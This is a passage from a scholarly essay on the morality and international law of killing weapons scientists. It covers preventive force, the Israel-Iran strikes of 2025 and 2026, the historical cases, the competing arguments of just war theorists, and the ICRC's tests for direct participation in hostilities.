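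These are mainly rules about when to fight. McMahan criticizes a similar list of standards by the political scientist Michael Doyle for the same reason, and wants to add the condition that the people attacked must have done something to make themselves liable to attack.

### The last chance to act

Defenders of preventive force reply that a government that waits for certainty may get it too late to act. Someone who will be immobilized in a hospital bed cannot wait to act until an enemy enters the room. The Osirak reactor was about to start operating, and bombing it afterward could have released a catastrophic amount of radioactive material. Luban also takes seriously the argument that Britain and France could have prevented a world war by attacking Germany before it finished rearming, but thinks it applies only to regimes as openly aggressive as Hitler's.

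In *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025), the legal scholar Nicholas Tsagourias applies this reasoning to Israel's attack on Iran on 13 June 2025. He argues that an attack can count as imminent when a state has reached its "last window of opportunity" to prevent it. A country may be unable to defend itself after a nuclear strike, so a right of self-defense that began only then would be worthless. Tsagourias reports that Britain, Australia and the United States accept a similarly broad reading of imminence. He cites the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who said in April 2025 that Iran had no nuclear weapon but was months rather than years away from one.

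This is a good argument for acting early, but a much weaker one for killing particular people. If time is running out, milder measures are less likely to work, which helps to show that force is necessary, but not that anyone has become liable to attack. You may kill the man with the diary because he has planned your murder and you have no other way to stop him. If the five-year-old were about to move somewhere we could never reach him, our decision would be more urgent, but he would still have done nothing to make himself liable.

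One objection to preventive killing is that it denies people the chance to change their minds. In notes titled *Targeted Killing in Morality and Law*, McMahan replies that it would be unjust to make innocent people bear a serious risk so that someone who intends to kill them can reconsider. He is writing about terrorists, who themselves intend to kill. A weapons scientist may not intend to kill anyone, because someone else will decide whether to use the weapon.

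### How a first strike changes the law

The United Nations Charter lets a state use force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, lists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among the scholars who read this literally and conclude that a state must suffer an attack before it may respond. Others, including Tsagourias, would allow force against an imminent attack.

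In peacetime, human rights law and ordinary criminal law govern killing, rather than the law of armed conflict. Officials may deliberately kill someone only when nothing less will protect life from an immediate danger. Otherwise they must arrest suspects and prove their guilt at trial. McMahan thinks murderers and terrorists have no moral right to a trial, but that the law should give everyone that right because governments make mistakes. In 1973, for example, Israeli agents in Norway killed a Moroccan waiter they mistook for a Palestinian terrorist leader.

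A foreign agent who kills a scientist in peacetime usually commits murder under local law. The agent's government also violates the other country's sovereignty and the scientist's right to life, although some governments deny that human rights treaties bind them abroad.

The rules become much more permissive once an armed conflict begins. Soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, even sleeping ones, without trying to arrest them, and the enemy cannot lawfully prosecute soldiers for such killings. Soldiers may also carry out attacks they expect to kill civilians, within the limits of proportionality. Human rights law still applies, but the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of armed conflict then determines which killings are arbitrary.

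Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, explains in Articles of War's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) that an armed conflict between states begins when they resort to armed force against each other. Under the widely held "first shot" theory, a single use of force is enough, though some scholars require more than a minimal amount.

Critics find it perverse that an attacker can trigger the more permissive rules of war by attacking. An early draft of Finkelstein's *Targeted Killing as Preemptive Action* (2010) calls this the bootstrapping problem. Suppose a government wants to kill the leader of a humane democracy. It cannot lawfully do so in peacetime. But if it starts a war, the leader may become a lawful target as commander of the armed forces, and the assassination attempt could itself start the war. Finkelstein compares this to provoking a man into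 a fight in order to kill him and then pleading self-defense, which most criminal codes do not allow.

Lawyers answer that a state that starts an unlawful war is still responsible for aggression even if it obeys the wartime rules, and its leaders may be too. The rules bind both sides equally because each will claim that the other started the war. The United Nations Human Rights Committee went further in 2018, saying in a non-binding statement that a state that kills people through an act of aggression thereby violates their right to life.

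Lawyers also disagree about whether the law of armed conflict covers the first strike. Zwanenburg reports that some scholars, among them Kevin Jon Heller, argue or at least suggest that the first strike triggers that law but is not itself subject to it. The strike would then fall under the stricter peacetime rules, which would remove part of the attacker's advantage. Zwanenburg finds it more convincing that the law of armed conflict applies as soon as an attack is launched, before it lands. Under his view, both the ban on attacking civilians and the permission to attack soldiers apply to the first strike.

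### Were Israel and Iran already at war?

The question of which rules govern a first strike does not arise if the two states were already in an armed conflict. Some commentators say Israel and Iran were in one before 13 June 2025, when Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities, commanders and scientists. On this view, Israel needed no new justification for using force. Tsagourias notes that Israel's letter to the Security Council also supports this view.

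One argument that Iran and Israel were still in an armed conflict starts from October 2024, when Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel and Israel later bombed Iran. Zwanenburg has little doubt that this was an armed conflict. On a common view, a conflict between states ends with a general close of military operations, when one can reasonably dismiss the likelihood that fighting will resume. Both countries kept preparing for more fighting, so perhaps the conflict had not ended. But Zwanenburg points out that they had not fought for more than six months. If they were still in an armed conflict, he argues, almost any tense pause would count as one, although armed conflict is supposed to be exceptional.

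The other argument is that Israel was already fighting Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis, all of which Iran supported. Those conflicts would have become conflicts with Iran if Iran had exercised "overall control" over one of the groups. Zwanenburg found no conclusive public evidence that it did.

This dispute matters more on Heller's view than on Zwanenburg's or Tsagourias's, because both of them think the law of armed conflict governed how Israel carried out its first strike either way. The two disagree about the scientists because they differ on whether such people take a direct part in hostilities. The dispute also matters beyond this case, because if a conflict can continue through months of quiet, governments can keep using wartime rules against people who reasonably believe they are living in peace.

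### The same engineer on Monday and Wednesday

Suppose a civilian engineer works on missile guidance at a government laboratory. A foreign state fears the program but is not in an armed conflict with her country. Its agents shoot and kill her outside her home. This is murder, and her country may try the agents for it. The shooting might start an armed conflict under the broadest version of the first-shot theory, but she would still be a civilian, and killing her would ordinarily be unlawful.

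Suppose instead that she survives Monday, and on Tuesday the foreign state bombs her country's airfields and a war begins. If the foreign state's agents shoot her outside her home on Wednesday, the shooting is still unlawful unless she was taking a direct part in hostilities, because she is still a civilian. It may now also be a war crime. But if a pilot bombs the laboratory on Wednesday and she dies at her desk, her death may be lawful, provided the laboratory is a military objective and the attack meets the rules on precautions and proportionality.

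The war makes a bigger difference to the soldier who guards the laboratory gate. Deliberately killing him on Monday would have been murder too, but on Wednesday the enemy is allowed to shoot him even if he is no danger to anyone at the time.

On McMahan's view, none of this changes whether the engineer is morally liable, because she did the same work before both days. If her government was planning an unjust attack and she knew it, she may have been liable on Monday, provided that killing her was necessary to stop the attack. If it was planning no such attack and she had done no other wrong, she was not liable on either day, and the foreign state could not make her liable by starting a war.

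## The killing of weapons scientists

Governments began planning to kidnap or kill nuclear scientists before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. In *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025), Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists at Georgia Tech, count nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They found at least four states that had done this (the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union) and nine national programs whose scientists had been victims.

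The count includes much more than killings, beginning with the race between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union to capture German scientists, whom both sides also wanted for their own programs. The count is also uncertain. Attackers rarely admit what they have done, so many of the attributions are allegations, and some threats have probably never become public.

### From Heisenberg to the Iran wars

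In the autumn of 1942 the physicist Victor Weisskopf wrote to Robert Oppenheimer, who was about to lead the scientific work on the American bomb, suggesting that the Allies kidnap Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, during a visit to Switzerland. *Overview: Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets* (Tobey, 2020) describes how this suggestion grew into a plan to kill him. In December 1944 American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball catcher, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg carried a pistol and had orders to put Heisenberg out of action if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. The decision was apparently Berg's alone. Heisenberg gave no such sign, and after he lamented at a dinner later that week that Germany was losing the war, the Americans lost interest in killing him.

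After the war, most of the victims worked for governments in the Middle East. In 1962 Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, killed Heinz Krug, whose German company helped supply Egypt's missile program, and tried to kill Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics expert. In June 1980 an attacker whom police never identified beat Yahia El-Meshad, the head of Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel room. The same year, according to Jordan and Whitlark, Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer as a warning to Europeans who were helping Iraq. In 1990 an unknown attacker killed Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery expert who had reportedly advised both Iraq and Iran.

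In January 2007, the Iranian nuclear physicist Ardeshir Hassanpour died, reportedly of gas poisoning, possibly in an industrial accident. In 2010, bombs killed the physics professor Masoud Ali-Mohammadi and the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi, who later led Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011. In January 2012, another bomb killed the deputy head of the Natanz enrichment plant as he drove to work (Garren 2016, *Science Under the Gun*). Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain for the early attacks, and all three denied involvement. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear program. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* attributes his killing, and several of the earlier ones, to Israel. Jordan and Whitlark count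 10 deaths among scientists in the Iranian program between 2007 and the start of the June 2025 war.

Israel carried out the June 2025 killings openly, while it bombed nuclear sites and air defenses. A day after the first strikes, its military named nine scientists it had killed, according to AFP's *Israel military says Friday strikes killed nine Iran nuclear scientists* (2025). Jordan and Whitlark, writing during the war, put the number at 14 or more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* gives a later total of almost 20, including 11 whom Israel named. Among the dead were Abbasi, who had survived the bomb in 2010, and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a theoretical physicist who headed one of Iran's universities.

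The record of the 2026 war is less complete. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) dates the first strikes to February 28 and the announcement of a deal to halt the fighting to mid-June. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, announced that it had killed the chairman and a former chairman of SPND, the Iranian organization it accuses of developing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In March the Associated Press (2026) corrected its alert *Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu says Israeli attacks have killed top Iranian nuclear scientists*, because Netanyahu had mentioned only one scientist killed and several others hit.

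Less senior people died too. PressTV's *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) profiles Mahsa Taheri, who worked on missiles. Salem and Shalev, reporting for CNN, investigated the death of Mohammad Reza Kia, whom his hometown buried as a martyr. They found a few research papers, an inactive social media page and a record of doctoral study in nuclear engineering that ended in 2017. Outsiders have almost no way of knowing whether he worked on a weapon.

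### What the killings achieved

Tobey argues that killing scientists can at best delay a nuclear program. Such programs depend on hundreds of key people, and a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb can replace a few of them. Tobey thinks the US Army would very likely have found another talented manager if General Leslie Groves had died while running the Manhattan Project. Jordan and Whitlark note that Iran may have thousands more nuclear scientists.

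An attacker also has to pick the right people. Someone who made great discoveries ten years ago may not be the person who can solve the program's next problem. Once a program has moved from theory to manufacturing, losing an engineer or a technician may set it back more than losing a famous physicist. Secrecy makes these judgments harder. The Allied physicists knew Heisenberg personally, and some had studied under him, yet they tended to overestimate his role in the German program.

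According to IANS's *Israel claims killing nine Iranian nuclear scientists in opening strikes*, Israel's military described the nine scientists it said it had killed in 2025 as major sources of knowledge with decades of experience. An Israeli envoy said that losing the whole group had set the program back by "quite a number of years." Dawn reports this claim alongside analysts' view that other scientists can take their place. The Institute for Science and International Security is closer to the Israeli view and thinks Iran lost its most capable people and may need far longer to recover.

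The killings may also have deterred recruits. The Institute reports that during the war Israel used social media to threaten a much larger group of scientists with death if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. According to its report, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*, the message was meant to warn scientists that joining such work would endanger them and potentially their families. It is much harder to find out whether young physicists have stayed away than to confirm that a particular scientist is dead.

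Later events suggest that the delay may have been short. On March 3, 2026, Israel struck a partly underground site where, it said, scientists were developing key components for a nuclear weapon. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Institute suspects that the site was important to Iran's efforts to recover from the June 2025 strikes. If so, Iran had people doing weapons work again within nine months of losing its leading experts. They may have been slower or less skilled than those killed, so the earlier killings could still have delayed the work. In May 2026 the Institute reported another major setback to the weapons work, again partly because of the deaths of central figures (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

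The killings have also hurt the states that want to restrain Iran, because scientists who fear for their lives guard secrets more carefully, which makes the program harder to monitor. Ynetnews' *'Dead men walking'* reports that after June 2025 Iran moved surviving scientists into hiding and divided responsibility for protecting them among several security agencies. Tobey had warned that assassinations would give governments a reason, or a pretext, to keep their experts away from international inspectors, who need to know who does what. Abbasi made this kind of complaint in 2011, when he told the International Atomic Energy Agency that sanctions documents had published the names and addresses of the scientists who were killed.

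Killing scientists can also harden a government's resolve. Ynetnews reports that the killings in Iran strengthened calls there to abandon the official position against nuclear weapons. Iranian state media treat the dead as national heroes. PressTV's *National Elites Day* (2026) honors the work of scientists and academics killed in both wars, whose fields ranged from nuclear technology to artificial intelligence. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that killing scientists may delay a program but is unlikely to end it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more.

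None of this evidence isolates the effect of the killings. In June 2025 Israel and the United States also bombed nuclear facilities, and Israel destroyed technical archives. Iran's progress also depends on its stockpile of enriched uranium, which killing scientists does not reduce. Scientific American reports that before that war Iran had 441 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about 10 weapons if enriched further.

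A program that stalls after an assassination might have stalled anyway. If Berg had shot Heisenberg in Zurich, Germany would still have failed to build a bomb, and historians might now cite the shooting as proof that killing scientists works. Comparing the programs in Jordan and Whitlark's collection with others would not solve this problem, because states attack scientists in the programs they fear most. The record therefore gives some support to the claim that killings delay programs, but very little to any estimate of how long.

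### Relatives and neighbors

Several of the 2025 strikes hit scientists at home. On June 13 a strike killed the 17-year-old son of Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives specialist whom the United States had sanctioned a month earlier. Sedighi Saber survived, but another strike killed him eleven days later, a few hours before the ceasefire, at his father-in-law's house in northern Iran, according to reports collected by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. A local official said the strike destroyed four homes, killed nine people and injured 33. Ynetnews' *'Iran's atomic bomb hope'* cites an opposition-linked outlet that reported 15 dead besides the scientist, including relatives.

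On June 20, a strike in Tehran killed a scientist and his wife and injured their daughter. Airwars treats the building as the family's home, but its entry also cites a BBC source who called it a safe house with security men inside. A government that hides its scientists among civilians endangers those civilians, but that doesn't make the wife or daughter less innocent.

Israel's earlier campaign against Palestinian militants is a rough comparison. Gross reports that Israeli forces killed 204 named militants and 115 civilians between September 2000 and January 2006, or more than one civilian for every two targets. The strike on Sedighi Saber killed about eight other people, even by the lower figure. One strike isn't enough to judge a whole campaign, but the Institute also reports that the June 2025 attacks killed many family members.

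### Meisels's argument from munitions workers

In *Assassination: Targeting Nuclear Scientists* (2014), Tamar Meisels asks whether attacks like these could be morally justified. She starts with the case against them. Scientists are civilians in law. The law against murder protects them in peacetime, and in war they have civilian immunity and the ban on perfidy, which is exploiting the enemy's respect for the rules, for example by attacking under a white flag. There are also strong moral arguments against assassination in particular. The term "targeted killing" usually refers to attacks on members of armed groups, and scientists don't belong to such groups.

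Meisels then points out that civilian immunity already has limits. Contemporary just war theorists treat civilians partly as combatants if they pose a threat or are responsible for an unjust one. Weapons manufacturers and their employees are not fully protected, as in Walzer's treatment of munitions workers. A scientist who designs a warhead contributes to the threat at least as directly as a worker who fills shells, so it is hard to see why the scientist should be fully protected if the worker is not.

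She concludes that some scientists involved in making weapons may, in some cases, be morally liable to direct attack. The law, by contrast, permits only proportionate collateral damage to them, meaning harm that an attacker foresees while aiming at something else. She does not base her conclusion on any particular view of the Iranian killings.

The analogy with munitions workers justifies at most some attacks on weapons scientists. Walzer permits attacks on these workers only while they are in the factory. Applied to scientists, his view might permit an attack on a weapons laboratory with people inside, but not shooting a scientist in her driveway. To justify the shooting, Meisels needs the other half of her argument, that people can lose their protection by being responsible for an unjust threat. That again raises the questions of what the scientist knew and whether killing her would stop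 the weapon.

Scientific work also makes the facts less certain. Workers in a shell factory know what shells are for, and in wartime the army fires them almost as fast as they can be made. Engineers who improve enrichment technology may not know whether their government will use it to produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, and their country may not be at war. In the Iranian cases before 2025, the analogy therefore also had to overcome the problem McMahan raises for all preventive killing, that the victims may not yet have done anything to become liable.

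### Garren on peace and war

David Garren examines an argument that could justify killing scientists in peacetime. Walzer allows some force short of war, such as blockades and no-fly zones, against brutal regimes with a record of aggression, even when no attack is imminent. If blockades are allowed even though they can kill many people, the argument goes, then a few assassinations, which would kill far fewer, should be allowed too.

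Garren replies that a state may choose assassination as a milder alternative to war only if it has a right to go to war, just as capturing a person is not justified as an alternative to killing them if killing them would be wrong. Iran had not attacked the United States or Israel when the scientists were killed, and it was several years from being able to build a bomb. He also doubts that Walzer's exception would restrain anyone, because Iran could describe the United States and Israel as aggressive regimes too. Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

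He then asks where a government would stop if it accepted killing scientists in peacetime to prevent a greater harm. It might also kill their spouses and children whenever that would be a more effective deterrent, or kill the construction workers who build the laboratories or students who plan to enter the field.

A defender of Meisels can answer part of this. A scientist's child bears no responsibility for the weapon, and a student has not yet contributed anything, so neither is liable. The construction worker is a harder case, but may contribute too little to be liable. This answer works only if the attacker aims to stop the people building the weapon. If the aim is to frighten other scientists into leaving, killing a child could work as well as killing the scientist. Israel reportedly warned that scientists' families might also be in danger, so this worry is not purely hypothetical.

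Garren is less strict about war. He thinks the scientists would have lost their immunity, at least while working on the bomb, if the United States had been at war with Iran for a just cause, the bomb had been intended for use against Americans or their allies, and Iran had clearly been likely to use it that way. He says the same of Oppenheimer and some of his colleagues. He would not extend this to a biologist who studies a lethal disease that someone could easily turn into a weapon. In his view, states may monitor such a person and take other peaceful precautions, but however great the potential harm, they may not kill someone who doesn't intend harm or whose intention they don't know.

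Garren and Meisels agree that a scientist's profession does not guarantee immunity. They differ more over what an attacker must show. Few real cases would meet Garren's conditions, because governments rarely know both what a particular scientist is doing and what that scientist's leaders will decide. His requirement of an attack or a truly imminent threat is open to the "last window" objection, but that objection concerns when a state may act, not whom it may kill.

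### Putting a name on a list

Gross objects to the idea that people can be listed for death because of their special responsibility. Daniel Statman had defended targeted killings by arguing that the terrorists targeted are personally responsible for atrocities. Gross thinks this defense mixes two incompatible justifications for killing. If the target is a criminal, the state owes him a trial. If he is an enemy in war, the state may kill him without one, but then his guilt doesn't make him a more legitimate target than any other fighter.

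His exception for fighters without uniforms avoids this problem. A carefully checked list of names can show that a man belongs to an armed force, as a uniform would, and being on the list implies nothing about his guilt.

This justification does not cover most weapons scientists, because they are not fighters in disguise and could all be correctly listed as civilians. A scientist who worked as a member of the armed forces might be an exception. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, suggests that Fakhrizadeh may have been one, but finds no confirmation that the scientists killed in 2025 were. To justify targeting any other scientist by name, an attacker has to appeal either to the danger the work creates or to the scientist's responsibility for it. Gross regards responsibility as a matter for a court.

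He also worries about how states compile the lists. Israel relied on Palestinian informers. Many cooperated because they were threatened or needed money, medical care or travel permits, and others wanted revenge. Informers like these can be wrong, and recruiting them damages the society they live in. The rewards that Israel offered Iranian informants in 2025 raise the same concern.

Gross suggests that an enemy might copy the practice. Palestinian militants, for example, could hunt young Israeli pilots at home on leave. Scientists could become targets in the same way, since Israel, the United States and every other nuclear power employ people who design or maintain weapons that their enemies fear.

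### A rule in other people's hands

Jeremy Waldron's *Can Targeted Killing Work as a Neutral Principle?* (2011) centers on the risk of abuse. Waldron imagines a law that lets governments kill named civilians who commit or plan terrorist atrocities. Its supporters picture their own side using it against Osama bin Laden, but everyone could invoke it, including people who call their opponents terrorists in bad faith. Waldron's examples include friendly governments as well as hostile ones. Britain denounced Jomo Kenyatta and Archbishop Makarios as terrorists before they became the leaders of independent Kenya and Cyprus. In 1988 South African agents tried to kill Albie Sachs, who lost an arm and an eye and later became a judge of the country's constitutional court.

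Under a rule allowing states to kill scientists who help build weapons for an unjust aggressor, each government would decide for itself who the aggressor was. Pakistan could apply the rule to Indian weapons designers and India to Pakistani ones, each sincerely believing the other was the aggressor.

One objection to Waldron is that people abuse the right of self-defense too, and nobody proposes to abolish it. He answers that in a well-run country the police investigate every killing for which someone claims self-defense, and a court decides the doubtful cases. Governments that kill their enemies abroad resist such investigations, sometimes for good reasons, such as protecting their sources. Officials planning a killing weeks in advance would have time for an independent review. But he thinks a review would be worth little unless it could stop a wrongful killing and lead to the prosecution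 of those who proposed it.

Waldron is also suspicious of how philosophers reach such exceptions. They find the reasons for letting soldiers kill soldiers, notice that they apply to some civilians, and revise the rule. He thinks they misunderstand where the rule came from. The laws of war permit killing combatants mainly because a total ban on killing would fail, while armies have shown they can learn to leave civilians alone. The line is crude, but soldiers and politicians under great pressure will sometimes respect it. If philosophers persuade them to replace it with a more exact one, those soldiers and politicians may respect neither.

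Waldron distrusts arguments like Meisels's analogy between munitions workers and scientists. But they disagree less than this suggests, because Meisels does not say that the law permits direct attacks on scientists, and Waldron admits that his test is meant for proposed laws and does not settle whether a particular killing might be morally justified. A government could accept that the law should forbid all such killings and still believe that breaking it once would be right.

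Waldron also raises an objection to that position that he takes from Kant. Kant held that states at war must not use assassins or poisoners, partly because such methods destroy the trust that the enemies will need to make peace. Waldron adds that these methods turn the citizens who carry them out into murderers, and that they remain murderers after the emergency has passed. Many soldiers would reply that they see no such difference between shooting a sentry and shooting a weapons designer. But the Iranian case gives some support to the point about trust, since Tobey thought the early killings were likely to harden Iran's negotiating position.

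### At home or in the laboratory

Suppose a state has good evidence that a scientist is designing a warhead. It could bomb the laboratory during working hours, which would kill her, or it could kill her at home. Does it matter which it chooses?

Bombing a laboratory destroys equipment, records and half-finished components as well as killing people. The attacker can truthfully say that the building would have been worth bombing empty, and that it regards the deaths as a side effect. It cannot say this about an attack on a scientist's house, where her death is the whole purpose. People who accept the doctrine of double effect will therefore see an important difference between the two attacks. But the difference disappears if the attacker times the raid so that the laboratory will be full, because it is then trying to kill the scientists there too.

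The functional account also distinguishes the two cases, because the scientist is doing the threatening work at her desk but not while she eats dinner at home. One could object that a designer, unlike a worker in a shell factory, carries dangerous knowledge with her. She may solve a problem away from the laboratory, and destroying the laboratory will not destroy what she knows. This difference is real, but treating it as grounds for attack would justify too much. A retired designer has the same knowledge, as does a professor who teaches the subject and has never worked for the military. If dangerous knowledge were enough to make someone a target, both would be targets for life.

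For those who base liability on responsibility, where a scientist is attacked does not affect whether she is liable. The location matters only because it changes who else is likely to die and whether a milder measure would work. A raid on a laboratory may kill dozens of cleaners, guards and junior technicians, whereas a gunman at her door may kill nobody else, so someone who cares only about sparing the innocent could prefer the assassin. The missile strike on Sedighi Saber had the advantages of neither a laboratory raid nor a gunman, since it hit a family's house and killed the people around him as well.

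The attacker's reason for killing a scientist matters more than where she is killed. In Lazar's terms, killing her to stop her from finishing a warhead removes an obstacle, whereas killing her to terrify her colleagues uses her death as a means. Killing scientists in their bedrooms, beside their families, is especially well suited to spreading fear. A state that does this while publicly warning other scientists that they and their relatives may be next can hardly claim that it only wanted to stop the work. Even if the scientist were liable to be killed, her liability would not justify threatening her children.

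## Whether a weapons scientist takes a direct part in hostilities

In wartime, whether an enemy may lawfully and deliberately kill a civilian scientist depends mostly on Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, which protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities." Neither Israel nor Iran is a party to the Protocol. But Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar at West Point, writes for the Lieber Institute that most lawyers regard this exception as customary law, which binds both countries anyway.

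A civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities also stops counting as a civilian when an attacker weighs incidental harm. Suppose 40 weapons designers and 10 cleaners are inside a laboratory. An attacker who bombs the building has to weigh 50 civilian deaths against the military advantage, or 10 if the designers are taking a direct part.

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) consulted legal experts, including Schmitt, for five years, but they could not agree on several points. In 2009 the ICRC published its own interpretation, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, and most of the argument about Iran's scientists starts from that document.

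### Three tests

The ICRC defines direct participation by a person's specific acts, not by their job or status. An act must pass three tests to count.

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy things that the law protects. Harm to the enemy's forces need not be violent, so a civilian who clears the enemy's mines or taps its high command's telephones meets the threshold. A civilian who refuses to act as an informant does not, because failing to help an army is different from harming it.

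Direct causation requires that the act itself cause the harm or be an integral part of a military operation that does. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian driving a truck full of ammunition. He is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities if he is delivering it to soldiers firing at the front, but not if he is taking it from a factory to a port for shipment to a distant storehouse. In the second case, the enemy may still attack the truck but must count the driver as a civilian.

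Belligerent nexus requires that the act be designed to support one side in the conflict by harming the other. Refugees who block a road as they flee may delay an army just as much as villagers who block it to help insurgents escape, but only the villagers' act has this nexus. The nexus depends on the purpose of the act, whatever the participants privately feel about it.

A scientist who knowingly works on a nuclear weapon for a country at war will usually meet the harm and nexus tests. Schmitt points out that merely possessing a bomb would harm the enemy's operations, because the enemy would have to avoid anything that might provoke the bomb's use. The bomb need not exist yet, since the ICRC requires only that harm be likely. The dispute is therefore mainly about causation.

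### One causal step

The ICRC interprets "direct" to mean that the act brings about the harm in one causal step. Work that only builds up a country's capacity to fight is indirect. Its examples include scientific research and the design, production and transport of weapons, unless the work is an integral part of a specific military operation. The ICRC rejects looser standards, such as "materially facilitating harm", because they would cover the entire war effort and expose much of the population to attack.

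On this view, a contribution is not direct just because it is important. An army cannot fight without food and ammunition, but the people who produce them take only an indirect part. A lookout at an ambush takes a direct part even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Distance does not matter, so someone who guides a missile from far away still causes the damage directly.

Other people have to produce the material, build the device, mount it on a missile and decide to launch it before a designer's drawings can lead to a nuclear explosion. But a scientist can also be involved more directly. The ICRC considers that civilians who load bombs onto an airplane for an attack take a direct part in hostilities, even if the airplane will not leave until the next day. By the same reasoning, a warhead designer who went to a missile base to prepare a weapon for a planned launch would lose her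 protection while she did so.

### The footnote on decisive expertise

In June 2025, lawyers argued intensely over a footnote to the ICRC's remark about research and design (number 122 in the published guidance, though Schmitt cites it as 121). According to the footnote, the experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but some doubted this for extreme situations in which one civilian's expertise was of "potentially decisive value for the outcome of an armed conflict." The example given is the nuclear weapons experts of the Second World War.

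The footnote refers to a November 2006 meeting, and the ICRC (2006) published a record of it. One participant recalled that the experts had been divided the year before over civilian specialists in decisive new weapons. Several others replied that, since the Second World War, the consensus had been that neither arms workers nor nuclear weapons experts take a direct part, whatever their value to the war effort. They might die when the enemy bombed their workplaces, but the enemy could not target them individually. One expert accepted this as the general rule but doubted that it would hold for people as important as the wartime bomb scientists.

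The record therefore shows only one expert clearly expressing this doubt at the meeting. Schmitt remembers more sympathy for the idea that context matters and that not all weapons are equal, which he found compelling. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025) describes an "overwhelming consensus" for the opposite view, which also goes beyond what the record shows.

An exception for decisive expertise would be hard to fit into the rest of the guidance, because it would treat a contribution as direct on the basis of its importance. The exception would also be narrow. Marten Zwanenburg writes in Articles of War that individual scientists today arguably matter less than Oppenheimer did. Israel's claim to have set Iran's program back by years concerned the loss of the whole group of scientists, so even if true, it would not show that any one of them was decisive.

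### People who build improvised bombs

The experts argued more fiercely about people who assemble improvised bombs. At the time of the meetings, these bombs were causing more coalition casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan than any other weapon. The ICRC held that someone who assembles and stores such a bomb in a workshop does not cause the harm directly, unlike someone who plants or detonates it.

According to Schmitt, the experts with military experience firmly rejected this. Insurgents often built the bombs in the areas where they would soon use them, so these experts saw assembly as part of the attack. They distinguished it from work in a distant munitions factory, whose products might never reach the battlefield. They also thought soldiers could attack assemblers who were away from the workshop.

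At the 2006 meeting, one expert contrasted a factory worker with a person in a basement who builds a bomb that explodes the next day on the road to Baghdad airport. Another objected that the law could not protect a state's arms workers better than it protects insurgents' bomb makers, because the rules must apply equally to both sides. The experts remained divided on whether building such bombs could count as preparation for a specific attack.

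Whether soldiers may also attack weapons scientists depends on why they may attack the person in the basement. If the reason is that her bomb will go off tomorrow in the next district, most weapons scientists are much further from the harm, because their work may take years and may never be used. The demand for equal treatment does not change this, since a government technician assembling a bomb for tomorrow's attack would be in the same position as the insurgent.

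If the reason is instead that the insurgents depend on her skill, the argument applies to scientists too. But it then also applies to many other people with rare skills, such as the engineer who keeps an aircraft factory running. That would abandon the distinction between military operations and the wider war effort, which the experts on both sides of the debate wanted to keep.

### Wider readings

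Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer who also took part in the expert meetings, drew the line differently in a 1990 article. He distinguished civilians who support the general war effort from those who work directly on the "military effort". He put the radar and rocket scientists of the Second World War in the second group and considered them far more like combatants than civilians.

Parks had also written the legal memorandum *Executive Order 12333 and Assassination* (1989) for the Office of the Judge Advocate General of the Army. Its rule of thumb is that a civilian is more likely to be a lawful target if the government excuses him from military service because he is worth more to the war in his civilian job. Parks's prime example was scientists in key posts in a vital weapons program. More than 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's staff were civilians, and he thought their work important enough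 to make them legitimate targets. He added that when the Allies bombed the German rocket center at Peenemünde, they considered killing its scientists as important as destroying the missiles.

Parks's rule of thumb covers too many people to be used on its own, since a government at war may also excuse miners, farmers and doctors from military service. He applied the rule only to war. In peacetime, he wrote, private citizens are entitled to immunity from deliberate violence by foreign states, though he allowed force in self-defense against an immediate threat.

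Völkerrechtsblog attributes to the United States the view that scientists in key posts are "quasi-combatants", a term that appears in Parks's memorandum. But the memorandum expressly says it is not a statement of policy. Schmitt reports that the official position is more general. The United States accepts that civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection, but not that every detail of Article 51(3) is customary law. Because it also never ratified the Protocol, it has more room to interpret the rule, but it does not follow that weapons scientists are lawful targets.

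The Lieber Institute's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* explains that the revised manual now also bars American forces from attacking a person they must presume to be a civilian unless the available information, assessed in good faith, indicates that the person is directly participating in hostilities.

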